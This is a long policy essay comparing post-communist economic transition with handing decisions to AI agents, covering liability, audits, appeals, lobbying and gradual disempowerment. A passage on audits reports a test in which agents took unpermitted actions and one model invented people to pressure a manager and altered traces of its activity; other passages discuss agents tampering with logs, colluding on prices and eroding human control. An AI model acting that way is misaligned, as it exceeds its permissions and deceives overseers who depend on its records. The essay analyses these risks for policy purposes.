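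Without a second price to watch, the bank can look at how large a discount customers need before they give up their loan officer. If most refuse a $30 discount, they value the human track and closing it would do real harm. If 95% accept $5, the bank could reasonably consider closing it. These responses are a better guide than a date fixed years ahead, which might lead officers to look for other jobs long before the track was due to close. But the bank should not be the only judge, because it saves money by closing the track and could make the human service so slow that customers leave it.

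Low demand alone would not be enough reason to let the guarantee lapse. The 5% who still want an officer may include people whose businesses the AI judges badly, such as a farm with one harvest a year or a shop whose owner has been ill. The regulator should first look at how the AI treats that group.

The bank may also need its officers to take over if the AI system fails. If 5% of the customers remain on the human track, officers decide 300 cases a year, which is about 200 hours of work and far too little to keep a whole lending department in practice. The human track could then satisfy everyone with a claim to it and still be useless as a backup. A bank that wants a working backup has to give its officers more cases than the guarantee requires.

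## Which institutions have to exist first?

China's dual track depended on a state that could still make a steel mill deliver its planned quota. Most governments in the former Soviet Union freed prices after losing that power, and output collapsed. Roland recalls that economists had not predicted the collapse. In textbook supply and demand, firms may respond weakly when they can set their own prices, but they have no reason to produce less than before.

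### How a supply chain breaks

Soviet factories often had only one supplier for each part and one buyer for their output. Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, argue that this became dangerous once the planners had gone. The planners had ordered each supplier to deliver, but afterwards each pair of firms had to agree on a price, and neither had another firm to trade with.

Suppose a mine sells ore to a steel mill, and the steel then passes through a parts plant and an engine works to a tractor factory. The finished tractor is worth 100, and nobody outside the chain wants the half-finished goods. No court will enforce a contract signed in advance, so each firm has to make its product before it bargains over the price. By then its costs are sunk, and it settles for half of the buyer's gain.

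| Sale | Value to divide | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Engine works to tractor factory | 100 | 50 |
| Parts plant to engine works | 50 | 25 |
| Steel mill to parts plant | 25 | 12.50 |

The mill can therefore offer the mine no more than 12.50. If a private trader offers 15 for the ore, the mine accepts and production stops along the whole chain. The economy loses a product worth 100 and gains a use of the ore worth 15. With *n* bargains after the ore is sold, the mill can pay at most 100 × (1/2)ⁿ, so longer chains break more easily. With seven bargains instead of three, an offer of 1 would be enough to stop production.

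The trader's offer does this damage only because nobody can enforce an agreement. A planner could order the mine to deliver. If contracts were enforceable, the five firms could agree beforehand to pay the mine more than 15 and share the rest.

A chain can also break because firms don't know one another's alternatives. In another of Blanchard and Kremer's examples, a factory needs four inputs and makes goods worth 1 for each. Every supplier has an outside offer between 0 and 1 that only the supplier knows. The factory does best by offering each supplier 0.8, and the chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Total output falls by a quarter on average, even though the factory was the best use for every input.

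Losses can be larger when workers expect each other to leave. Suppose each worker in a firm produces 1 if all the key workers stay, but only 0.2 if the firm has to replace any of them. Their outside offers range from 0 to 1.01, and each must decide whether to stay before knowing what the others will do. With two key workers, the firm loses 8% of its expected output. With three, it loses 79%, because each leaves for fear that another will.

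Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny blamed the diversion of supplies on partly freed prices, which suggests that governments should free all prices. In Blanchard and Kremer's account, supply chains can break even when every price is free. Survey evidence gives their account some support. Russia freed most prices in January 1992, yet 46% of the industrial firms surveyed that year reported shortages of materials, and 22% still did in 1995. In Poland, the share of firms held back by shortages of supplies or workers fell from 37% in January 1990 to 10% in April. Blanchard and Kremer suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that Polish firms were less specialised and could more easily turn to Western suppliers.

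They also compared changes in the output of 159 goods in nine countries, mostly between 1992 and 1994. Average output fell by 46%. It fell by roughly 3 to 8% more for goods whose complexity was one standard deviation higher, depending on which other variables the equation included. This supports the theory but leaves most of the collapse to be explained by other causes. The measure of complexity is also crude, and ranks logging as more complex than railway equipment. Marin and Schnitzer reproduced the result in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, using data on 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997.

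Sieroń puts more weight on the collapse of trade within the Soviet bloc. Finland was a market economy with working courts, but it had a similar recession after losing its Soviet customers. Better institutions would therefore not have prevented the whole fall in output. Lost foreign trade doesn't seem to explain everything either. Blanchard and Kremer cite a 1993 survey in Kyrgyzstan in which industries that bought more of their materials abroad were no more likely to report shortages.

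### Laws that nobody enforces

Enforceable contracts would have saved the tractor chain. Roland notes that Russia adopted new company, commercial and financial laws, often with help from prominent scholars. But its courts and police failed to enforce them. Reformers had worried about a state that interfered too much, and few had expected one too weak to control organised crime or collect taxes from large companies.

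*The Invisible Hand and the Grabbing Hand* (Frye and Shleifer, 1997) reports a survey of 105 shop-owners in Moscow and Warsaw. The Moscow shop-owners relied much more on private protection and faced far more regulation and corruption. The state both failed to protect them and interfered with them, so shrinking it would not have been enough.

Many Russian businesses paid for a *krysha*, or "roof". Frye and Zhuravskaya use the term for organisations, some legal and some criminal, that sold protection, and found that shopkeepers mainly saw them as a substitute for the police and the courts. By 2010, 18 years after Russia freed its prices, extortion rackets and contract killings had declined dramatically, according to Gans-Morse's survey of 301 firms in eight Russian cities (*Threats to Property Rights in Russia*, 2012).

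*Law Enforcement and Transition*, by Roland and Verdier, shows that weak enforcement can sustain itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the police can investigate 100 firms a year, cheating earns a firm 100, and the fine is 1,000. If 200 firms cheat, each has a 50% chance of being caught and an expected fine of 500, so cheating doesn't pay. If 2,000 firms cheat, the expected fine is only 50, and honest firms have a reason to cheat too. Cheats also pay less tax, which leaves less money for the police. The same country can therefore settle into either widespread cheating or little cheating. Roland and Verdier consider two ways to reach the state with little cheating. Either the government keeps direct control of some resources while a free sector grows beside it, as in China, or the country joins the European Union.

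Shleifer (1997) argues in *Government in transition* that Russia's slow reform of its government may explain why the country did worse than Poland after adopting similar economic reforms. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparing two countries that also differed in many other ways.

### Roland's minimum and Sieroń's reply

At a minimum, Roland wants institutions from the start that set the rules, restrain the worst behaviour and make the future less uncertain. The rest can develop by trial and error, and the transitional institutions used in the meantime may look odd to someone from an established market economy.

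His main example is China's township and village enterprises. Chinese courts gave private factories little protection from officials who wanted their profits. Factories that local governments owned were safer because they helped pay for public services, which gave officials a reason to keep them going. Unlike many state firms, they also had to cover their own costs. This arrangement gave managers some security without secure private property, but it depended on local governments having both the power to protect a factory and an interest in doing so. Most of these enterprises later became private.

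Sieroń replies that delaying reform until institutions exist tends to delay the institutions too. Poland passed laws on bankruptcy, insurance and monopolies in 1990, the year it freed most prices, and set up a stock exchange in 1991. Following Havrylyshyn, Sieroń explains that fast reformers built more institutions because their leaders wanted both free markets and the institutions to support them. He adds that markets are institutions themselves. In the economist Vernon Smith's experiments, people traded successfully under very simple rules.

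The two sides disagree about whether missing institutions will arrive quickly enough once markets open. Each says the other misrepresents its position. Roland denies wanting perfect institutions first, and the Czech reformer Václav Klaus, whom Sieroń cites, denied that fast reformers thought institutions unimportant. The institutions largely arrived in time in Poland but not in Russia. Poland also had the prospect of joining the European Union, so it is again hard to tell how much of the difference was due to speed.

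Businesses can create some institutions for themselves. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* describes business associations that formed spontaneously after the planners left and helped firms coordinate production and trade. Marin and Schnitzer argue that barter served a similar purpose in Ukraine, because goods could be used as security when nobody could enforce a debt. Sieroń's case is strong for institutions like these but weaker for courts and police, which need the power to compel people. Russian shopkeepers who tried to replace courts and police ended up paying a *krysha* for protection.

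### What AI agents lack

Hadfield and Koh argue that people built market institutions for themselves, and that AI agents will need their own versions. Personal identity is itself partly a legal invention. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to tax people, and ancient Athenians had to be registered citizens to own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies also have to register before they can sue or be sued, but no comparable system exists for AI agents.

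The table gives a plausible minimum for agents that spend money or make binding decisions.

| Institution | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks on whose agent is acting | A general register that ties each agent to someone who answers for it |
| Recorded mandates | Signed records of what a user asked for and approved | Limits that follow a task through every company involved |
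| Liability | Ordinary contract and product law, and protection for card payments | A clear rule for purchases that were authorised but wrong |
| Dispute resolution | Card disputes, complaints and courts | Shared evidence, and a way to correct one error across many cases |
| Audit | Developers' logs and tests | A reliable account of why an agent acted, and outside access to how developers trained it |
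| Competition rules | Laws against agreements to fix prices | A settled test for agents that raise prices without an agreement |

### Identity and mandates

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of how accurate records can fail to settle a dispute. A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from her account, the payment company has a charge, and the agent's provider has her instruction not to buy. Nothing connects the charge to the task she set. The agent could pay because she had given it general access to her account weeks earlier, and the retailer never saw her new instructions.

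To prevent this, the agent's provider could turn her request into limits that other companies can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". She would approve the limits, and the provider would sign a record linking her account, the agent and the task. The retailer could then check the record before accepting the order.

Payment companies have built part of this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep records in real time, and would direct the national standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify a delegation. Fortune points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

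### Liability for a wrong purchase

A perfect record of the user's consent does not determine who should pay for an agent's mistake. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the seller, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and there is no clear rule for deciding which.

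AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so they can't own property or owe damages, according to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Hadfield and Koh consider two solutions. One is to register every agent to a person or company that is accountable for everything it does, but the law seldom holds people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The other is to make agents legal persons, as the law did with corporations. Each agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize, or a judgment against it would be worthless.

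Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 1% of bookings have the wrong dates and each mistake costs $1,800, so the average loss is $18 per booking. Checking everything would take $20 worth of the user's time, while the provider could prevent most of these mistakes by spending 10 cents to ask her to confirm the dates. If she bears the loss, checking isn't worth her time and the provider has little reason to help. If the provider bears it, it will spend the 10 cents. The card industry spread chip technology with a similar rule, which made whichever party had not adopted it pay for certain kinds of fraud.

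If providers pay for every mistake, users have less reason to write clear instructions, so the rule needs exceptions. It would still be better than leaving it unclear who pays in each case. Wagman also wants agents to have a duty of loyalty to their users, because a platform that earns fees from sellers may steer purchases towards those sellers. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through its wallet at launch, but that could change.

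### Appeals and the Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when automated decisions are made faster than the system for correcting them can handle. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. It relied on simple data matching and arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense. It compared benefit records with yearly income from the tax office and, where details were missing, spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

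Averaging a person's yearly income across fortnights can produce a debt they don't owe. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is $26,000, so averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she appears to have been overpaid. She then has to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years ago.

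In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

People could appeal, and some won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his rulings or stop the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of his rulings. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case before the Federal Court.

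A right to appeal one decision at a time is not enough when an AI system repeats the same error thousands of times. An appeals body needs to publish its findings and be able to suspend a whole class of decisions. The organisation that uses the system should also have to prove its claim. Robodebt's error was easy to explain, because the scheme divided annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, but an error inside a modern AI system may be much harder to find.

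### Audits of systems that people cannot understand

In ordinary business, one party often has facts the other lacks. A bank may not know how much a borrower owes elsewhere, but it can ask for documents and understand them. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a deeper problem he calls asymmetric understanding. An AI agent may predict how people will respond, while people systematically misread the agent because they can't translate its way of deciding into their own concepts.

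His main illustration is a 2016 game of Go between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and only later understood how much it had helped AlphaGo win. Go players could study the move afterwards, but a bank that misreads an agent's trade may lose money before anyone works out what happened.

Auditors can record all of a model's inputs and outputs, but with current methods they often can't reliably explain why it made a complex decision. Asking the model for its reasons may help them find errors, but its answer is another output and may not describe what caused the decision. Similarly, a person required to sign off on an action that nobody understands can be blamed for it but has no control over it.

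Brunnermeier presents this as a bad scenario to prepare for, not a description of all AI, and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh such risks. His discussion of aspirin suggests when auditors can do without an explanation. Doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, because its effects were stable and trials could measure them. An agent that pays routine bills may be similar, since an auditor can compare each payment with an invoice. An agent that negotiates loans is different because it adapts to the other side and may also adapt to the auditor.

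Auditors also need records that the agent can't change, because an agent could tamper with its own log. Brunnermeier reports a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 actions they had no permission to take, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worst. It invented people to put pressure on the manager of a software project and altered traces of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the providers' cybersecurity safeguards, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

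Regulators also lack access to information about advanced AI models. They can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging an advanced AI model also requires information about its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Governments cannot easily build a comparable model to study because training one costs too much.

### Competition without conspiracy

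To enforce competition law, regulators usually look for an agreement between rivals. Simulated AI traders manipulated prices without one, and Hadfield and Koh cite similar evidence from pricing experiments and from German petrol stations. One explanation is that the agents stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. A supplier could also sell competing shops the same kind of agent because that agent keeps prices high, and the shops could then collude without communicating.

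For financial markets, Brunnermeier proposes making firms liable for collusive outcomes and requiring them to prove their innocence, since an investigator may find no messages and no readable motive. But prices can rise together for innocent reasons, such as higher costs, and a firm that can't explain its own agent may be unable to show that this is what happened. His proposals for market design avoid this problem. An exchange could collect orders and settle them in frequent batches, or vary the settlement times at random. Either change would make it harder for agents to identify who had undercut them and retaliate.

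### Which institutions can wait

Sieroń's argument applies to some of these institutions. For example, engineers will probably learn what a mandate should record by watching agents use simple mandates. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity, credentials and payments, because every company gains when systems work together. They work badly for liability, because each company writing the standards would rather someone else paid. Similarly, post-communist businesses formed their own associations, but these could not replace the courts.

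Public authorities should therefore settle liability and appeals before agents receive wide mandates, while the standards for identity and mandates can improve with use. Brunnermeier worries about the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands. People can also narrow that gap by building institutions faster, so settling liability and appeals first does not necessarily mean slowing AI down.

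A guarantee could serve as a transitional institution. The agent's provider would refund any purchase that broke the user's recorded instructions, up to $500, regardless of fault. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong and the average loss was $100, the guarantee would cost 10 cents per purchase. Whoever reviewed a claim would only have to compare the purchase with the instructions, not explain how the agent had decided. Some customers would make false claims, and the guarantee would do nothing about price-fixing, but it would cover small purchases while legislators worked out a better rule.

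A refund would not help someone whom an AI system wrongly refused a loan or a benefit. They may need the decision reversed within days, and they never authorized the system to act for them. When a system makes decisions about people who did not choose it, an appeals body with the power to stop the system has to be ready on the first day.

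## Can a gradual handover still go wrong?

A slow handover leaves time to settle liability and set up appeals, but the people who gained from the first steps may block this work. In several post-communist countries, those who gained from early reforms blocked later ones, and reform stalled halfway. A handover to AI could also go wrong if it never stalls, because people might pass on one decision after another until they no longer have the power to take any of them back.

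### Winners who block the next reform

In the early 1990s, most advisers worried about the people who would lose from reform. They expected living standards to fall before they rose, a pattern economists call the J-curve, and feared that people would vote the reformers out before the gains arrived. Many therefore wanted to shield governments from public pressure.

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but that the reforms mostly survived. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 but kept its market economy. Across the region, the World Bank's reform scores fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly. Merlevede and Schoors counted many more reversals, so governments probably reversed reforms more often than Hellman's early figures suggest.

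According to Hellman, most of the obstruction to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Managers of state enterprises bought oil at low domestic prices and sold it abroad at world prices. Others took cheap state credit meant for production and lent it out at high interest. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions. These people wanted to stop reform where it was, not bring back central planning, because the next steps would have ended their profits.

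A few people can keep a whole country in this position, which economists call the partial-reform trap. Suppose complete reform would make each of 100 people 1 better off. Half-finished reform makes five insiders 6 better off each and everyone else 0.8 worse off, so the country as a whole loses 46. Finishing the reform would then make each insider 5 worse off and everyone else 1.8 better off. The others could pay the insiders 25 in total to accept this and still be much better off. But 95 people would have to organise for a small gain each, and the insiders would have to trust them to pay afterwards. Roland doubts that a half-reformed economy can last if reforms depend on each other, but the one in this example can last as long as the five insiders can block the next step.

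Hellman took the countries that had avoided war and grouped them by how far they had freed their markets. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly people share income.

| How far the countries had freed their markets | Average fall in output, 1989–94 | Average rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest | 19% | 18% |
| Upper middle | 35% | 43% |
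| Lower middle | 43% | 53% |
| Least | 28% | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures, as Hellman's theory predicts. He also found more reform in countries with wider political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and larger governing coalitions (0.72). He concluded that governments should restrain the winners by giving the losers more say, which is the opposite of shielding reformers from the public.

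Hellman acknowledges that these comparisons can't establish cause, and he had no direct measure of the winners' power. The most democratic reformers were often also the countries closest to joining the European Union. *Perils of Polarization* offers another explanation for stalled reform, that ex-communist and anti-communist factions blocked each other and neither could carry out its programme. Restraining the winners would not have ended that kind of deadlock.

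China doesn't fit the theory well either. Its middlemen profited for years from the gap between plan and market prices, but they did not stop the state from closing it, even though the losers had no vote. A state strong enough to overrule the winners may sometimes be able to finish a reform without giving the losers a vote.

### Russia's oligarchs

Russia is the best-known case of the trap, but rapid privatisation helped create it there. Enterprises gained private owners while the state still lacked working courts and was handing out cheap credit. Hellman reports that managers who became owners then blocked effective rules for holding them to account.

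In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from a few domestic banks and gave them shares in large oil and metals companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks' owners gained control of the companies very cheaply. These owners, who became known as oligarchs, helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign in 1996. By Hellman's figures, inequality in Russia had already doubled before these deals, and the richest fifth's share of income had risen by 20 percentage points. *The Rigidity of the Russian Partial Reform Equilibrium* (Mård, 2018) describes a mixture of liberal and illiberal policies that was still entrenched more than two decades later.

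The trap therefore seems to depend less on speed than on how far some reforms run ahead of others. Even a government that tries to reform everything at once will have gaps, since it can free prices in a day but needs years to break up a monopoly. Going slowly can keep these gaps open longer, which gives the winners more time to buy influence. Moving fast is especially risky when it creates owners, who are much harder to remove than managers with a temporary price advantage.

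### Who gains from half-delegated decisions

For AI, finishing the reform means adding the institutions that make delegation safe, such as clear liability, audits and appeals. It doesn't require delegating everything. The early winners would be those who profit from delegation while these institutions are missing. They could include companies that sell agents, platforms that charge sellers for access to those agents, and executives who get credit for lower costs while errors harm customers.

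In the earlier travel example, mistakes cost users an average of $18 per booking, or $180 million a year for a provider that handles 10 million bookings. Suppose a new law made the provider pay for these losses, and the provider prevented 90% of them by spending 10 cents per booking. Users would save $180 million, while the provider would pay $19 million, made up of $1 million for prevention and $18 million for the remaining losses. If it couldn't pass this cost on, it would have a strong reason to lobby against the law. Few users would lobby for the law, because each has only a few dollars at stake.

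AI companies and their investors have tried to influence the rules. They have given heavily to super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

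*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses campaign records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries for the 2026 congressional elections. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First spent even more to support him. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

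The industry did badly in the general election too. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost. Stan reports that the most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

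In these campaigns, unlike in Hellman's account, the winners disagree among themselves and have not obtained a veto. Most of the lobbying is also about safety rules for AI models, not about who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase. But the election results are only weak evidence that the winners can be kept in check, because Hellman expected winners to prevail in the many small decisions made between elections, when few voters are watching. The rules on agents' liability will probably be settled in such decisions.

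### Losing the power to correct mistakes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the danger of a handover that doesn't stop. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people's labour, knowledge and cooperation. AI could remove this dependence, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

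In the economic part of the argument, a firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outperform one that waits for a manager, so competition pushes other firms to follow. Workers now receive about 60% of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. If AI replaces workers, most people lose their wages and then much of their influence as customers. Firms and workers may also stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to replace them, which speeds up the change. Meanwhile the economy could grow quickly, so the usual statistics would show little sign of the problem.

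*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests a gradual handover could start to go wrong before AI agents work alone. People will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, competition will still favour them.

Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could create, select and spread ideas among themselves without that limit. They could also find messages that exploit people's weaknesses faster than society learns to resist them. This matters for the handover of economic decisions because people who rely on AI for news and advice may not learn that a handover has gone badly, or may come to see human control as old-fashioned.

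Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, of which 80 comes from wages. If a tenth of the workers go on strike, it loses 8. If AI reduces the share from wages to 20, the same strike costs it 2. AI could also do the work of officials and police, who can now refuse an order they think is wrong. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

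One of these systems may not protect people from the others, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income solves the problem of lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that relies less on them.

This argument undermines the main reason for gradualism. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, going slowly is useful because the government can learn from the first step and still turn back. In a handover to AI, perhaps no single step will reveal a problem, and each step weakens the people who would have to reverse the handover. A slow handover would then have the drawbacks of delay without its main benefit.

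### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of oil states. Governments and companies invest in people partly because people make them money. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools or encourage new businesses. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil production still needs some workers and the oil eventually runs out.

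Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as much as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Their own examples show that such income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from Eibl and Hertog, who attribute such differences to the threats that rulers think they face. Norway, which was a democracy before it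 found oil, has done better still. These cases suggest that people should secure their political power before the money arrives, since it may be hard to win afterwards.

### Owners and voters

An obvious reply is that people will still own the companies and elect the governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers and strong reasons to keep control. The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few hands. Its guess is that either this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as intended.

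I find this convincing about the people at the top, but it offers little protection to anyone else. Someone who earns $60,000 in wages and $2,000 from savings would keep her savings but lose her wages, which are 97% of her income. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks the pressing question is who controls the people who control AI. In his worst case, which he calls a tail risk, the elite no longer needs the rest of the population and has no reason to keep public education or democracy.

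Small shareholders may not have much control either. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, reports that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, changed its law to let some large early investors effectively control company boards. Pension funds still own their shares but have less power to hold insiders to account.

Someone who keeps the right to decide can still lose real authority to an adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only give advice. Each time a person follows the advice, it has more influence on her next decision. Suppose the AI's advice starts with a weight of 10% in her decisions, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%. After ten rounds its weight is 69%, even though she still makes every decision herself. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast this happens in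 practice, but a voter or company director could lose influence in the same way.

### A personal AI for everyone

Giving each person an AI that works for them could offset some of this. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that delegates representing people's political interests could fix many oversight problems. A delegate could read a 900-page bill or check a lender's terms, which few people have time to do.

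But companies and governments would have delegates too, probably with more computing power. People could lose out without noticing, as some did in Anthropic's Project Deal. A company can also direct thousands of agents towards one goal, while a million citizens want different things. Personal AIs would probably help people most if everyone had access to a good one and the law limited how much a richer opponent could gain by spending more. That again depends on a government that still answers to its citizens.

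### Whether institutions would adapt

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but little that would slow it down. Yet people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives society time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it.

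The 2026 elections support this objection. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

However, resistance may not appear where it is most needed. Neighbours can see a data centre, but a borrower may never know that an AI system charged her too much. Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* gives the American dockworkers' union, which blocked port automation, as its example of successful resistance. The dockworkers could fight because they were well organised and the ports still needed them. Such resistance protects people who already have bargaining power, which AI could take away.

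*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that test, no permanent disempowerment has happened yet. AI systems still make few large economic decisions alone, and voters have just defeated several of the industry's candidates. The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists of a plausible mechanism and some historical parallels. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) traces a path from treating human deliberation as an expense to being unable to challenge AI at all, but this is a scenario set around 2049. Waiting for proof would still be risky, because by then people might no longer have the means to respond.

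### What a plan needs besides slowness

Both dangers suggest that a mandate should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Its supporters then have to argue for keeping it. If it continues by default, anyone who wants to withdraw it has to overcome opposition from those who profit from it. Hellman's findings suggest that people affected by the decisions should take part in the renewal review. For a bank's lending system, these would include small-business borrowers and some of the applicants it refused.

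Regulators can also use the winners' desire to expand. They could bar agents from making larger loans until an appeals body has handled a certain number of cases. A vendor that wants the larger market would then have a reason to support appeals. In Russia, the new owners got the companies first and had little to gain from the rules that should have come with them.

Reviewing each transfer separately can miss harm that comes from the total number of transfers. Suppose a government could hand over twenty kinds of decision and save 2 on each. People need to keep at least five to be able to notice and correct a serious mistake, and losing that ability costs 100. Handing over fifteen would save 30, while handing over all twenty would lose 60 overall. A reviewer who looks only at the sixteenth transfer will see a saving of 2 and approve it, and waiting a year between transfers only delays the loss.

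The government therefore needs a limit on the total authority it transfers. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so the limit should leave a wide margin. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could help set it, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount AI spends without supervision. Even when a person signs a decision, it should count towards the limit if staff almost always accept what the AI proposes. Otherwise firms could stay under the limit by adding signatures.

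A limit can itself create a partial-reform trap. If a regulator allows only ten banks to use AI for large loans, those ten gain an advantage over their rivals and will lobby to keep the number at ten. The regulator could auction the permissions for a few years at a time, so that the public receives some of the profit and no bank can treat its place as permanent.

Limits also become harder to enforce as AI improves, because firms give up more by obeying them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and warn that countries which limit AI may fall behind those that don't. A national regulator can protect a careful bank from domestic rivals by holding them all to the same limit, but protecting it from foreign banks would take an international agreement.

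## Can authority be taken back?

Many of the governments that reformed fastest after 1989 wanted to stop a later government from restoring central planning. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* describes how moving fast could help by making the old system expensive to bring back. A company that gives its buying decisions to an AI agent, by contrast, usually wants to be able to take them back.

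### When irreversibility helps

People may invest in a change only if they trust it to last. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn 150 if a market reform survives, but only 40 if planning returns. If investors think the reform has an even chance of surviving, the factory is worth 95 on average and nobody builds it. If the government makes a return to planning so difficult that the reform's chance of surviving rises to 80%, the factory is worth 128.

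Delegating to AI can require similar trust. A supplier might have to spend $30,000 connecting its catalogue to a customer's agent, and won't if the customer may close the connection next month. The customer can reassure the supplier by promising to honour every order the agent places and to keep the connection open for two years, while remaining free to have people place the orders instead.

Irreversibility is dangerous when the change may turn out badly, or when the people deciding would profit from making it permanent. The reformers at least chose to make central planning hard to restore. A company can make it hard to take decisions back from an AI agent without meaning to, as experienced staff leave and engineers rebuild its systems around the agent.

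### What it costs to take decisions back

Undoing a decision is different from taking back the authority to make it. When Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the properties of a task, they mean whether a decision can be undone. For example, an agent can discard a draft email but can't recall one it has sent. A company may never recover money that its agent paid to a fraudster, but it can immediately stop the agent from making more payments. A cash forecast, by contrast, is easy to correct, but after five years of relying on an agent, the company may have nobody left who can make one.

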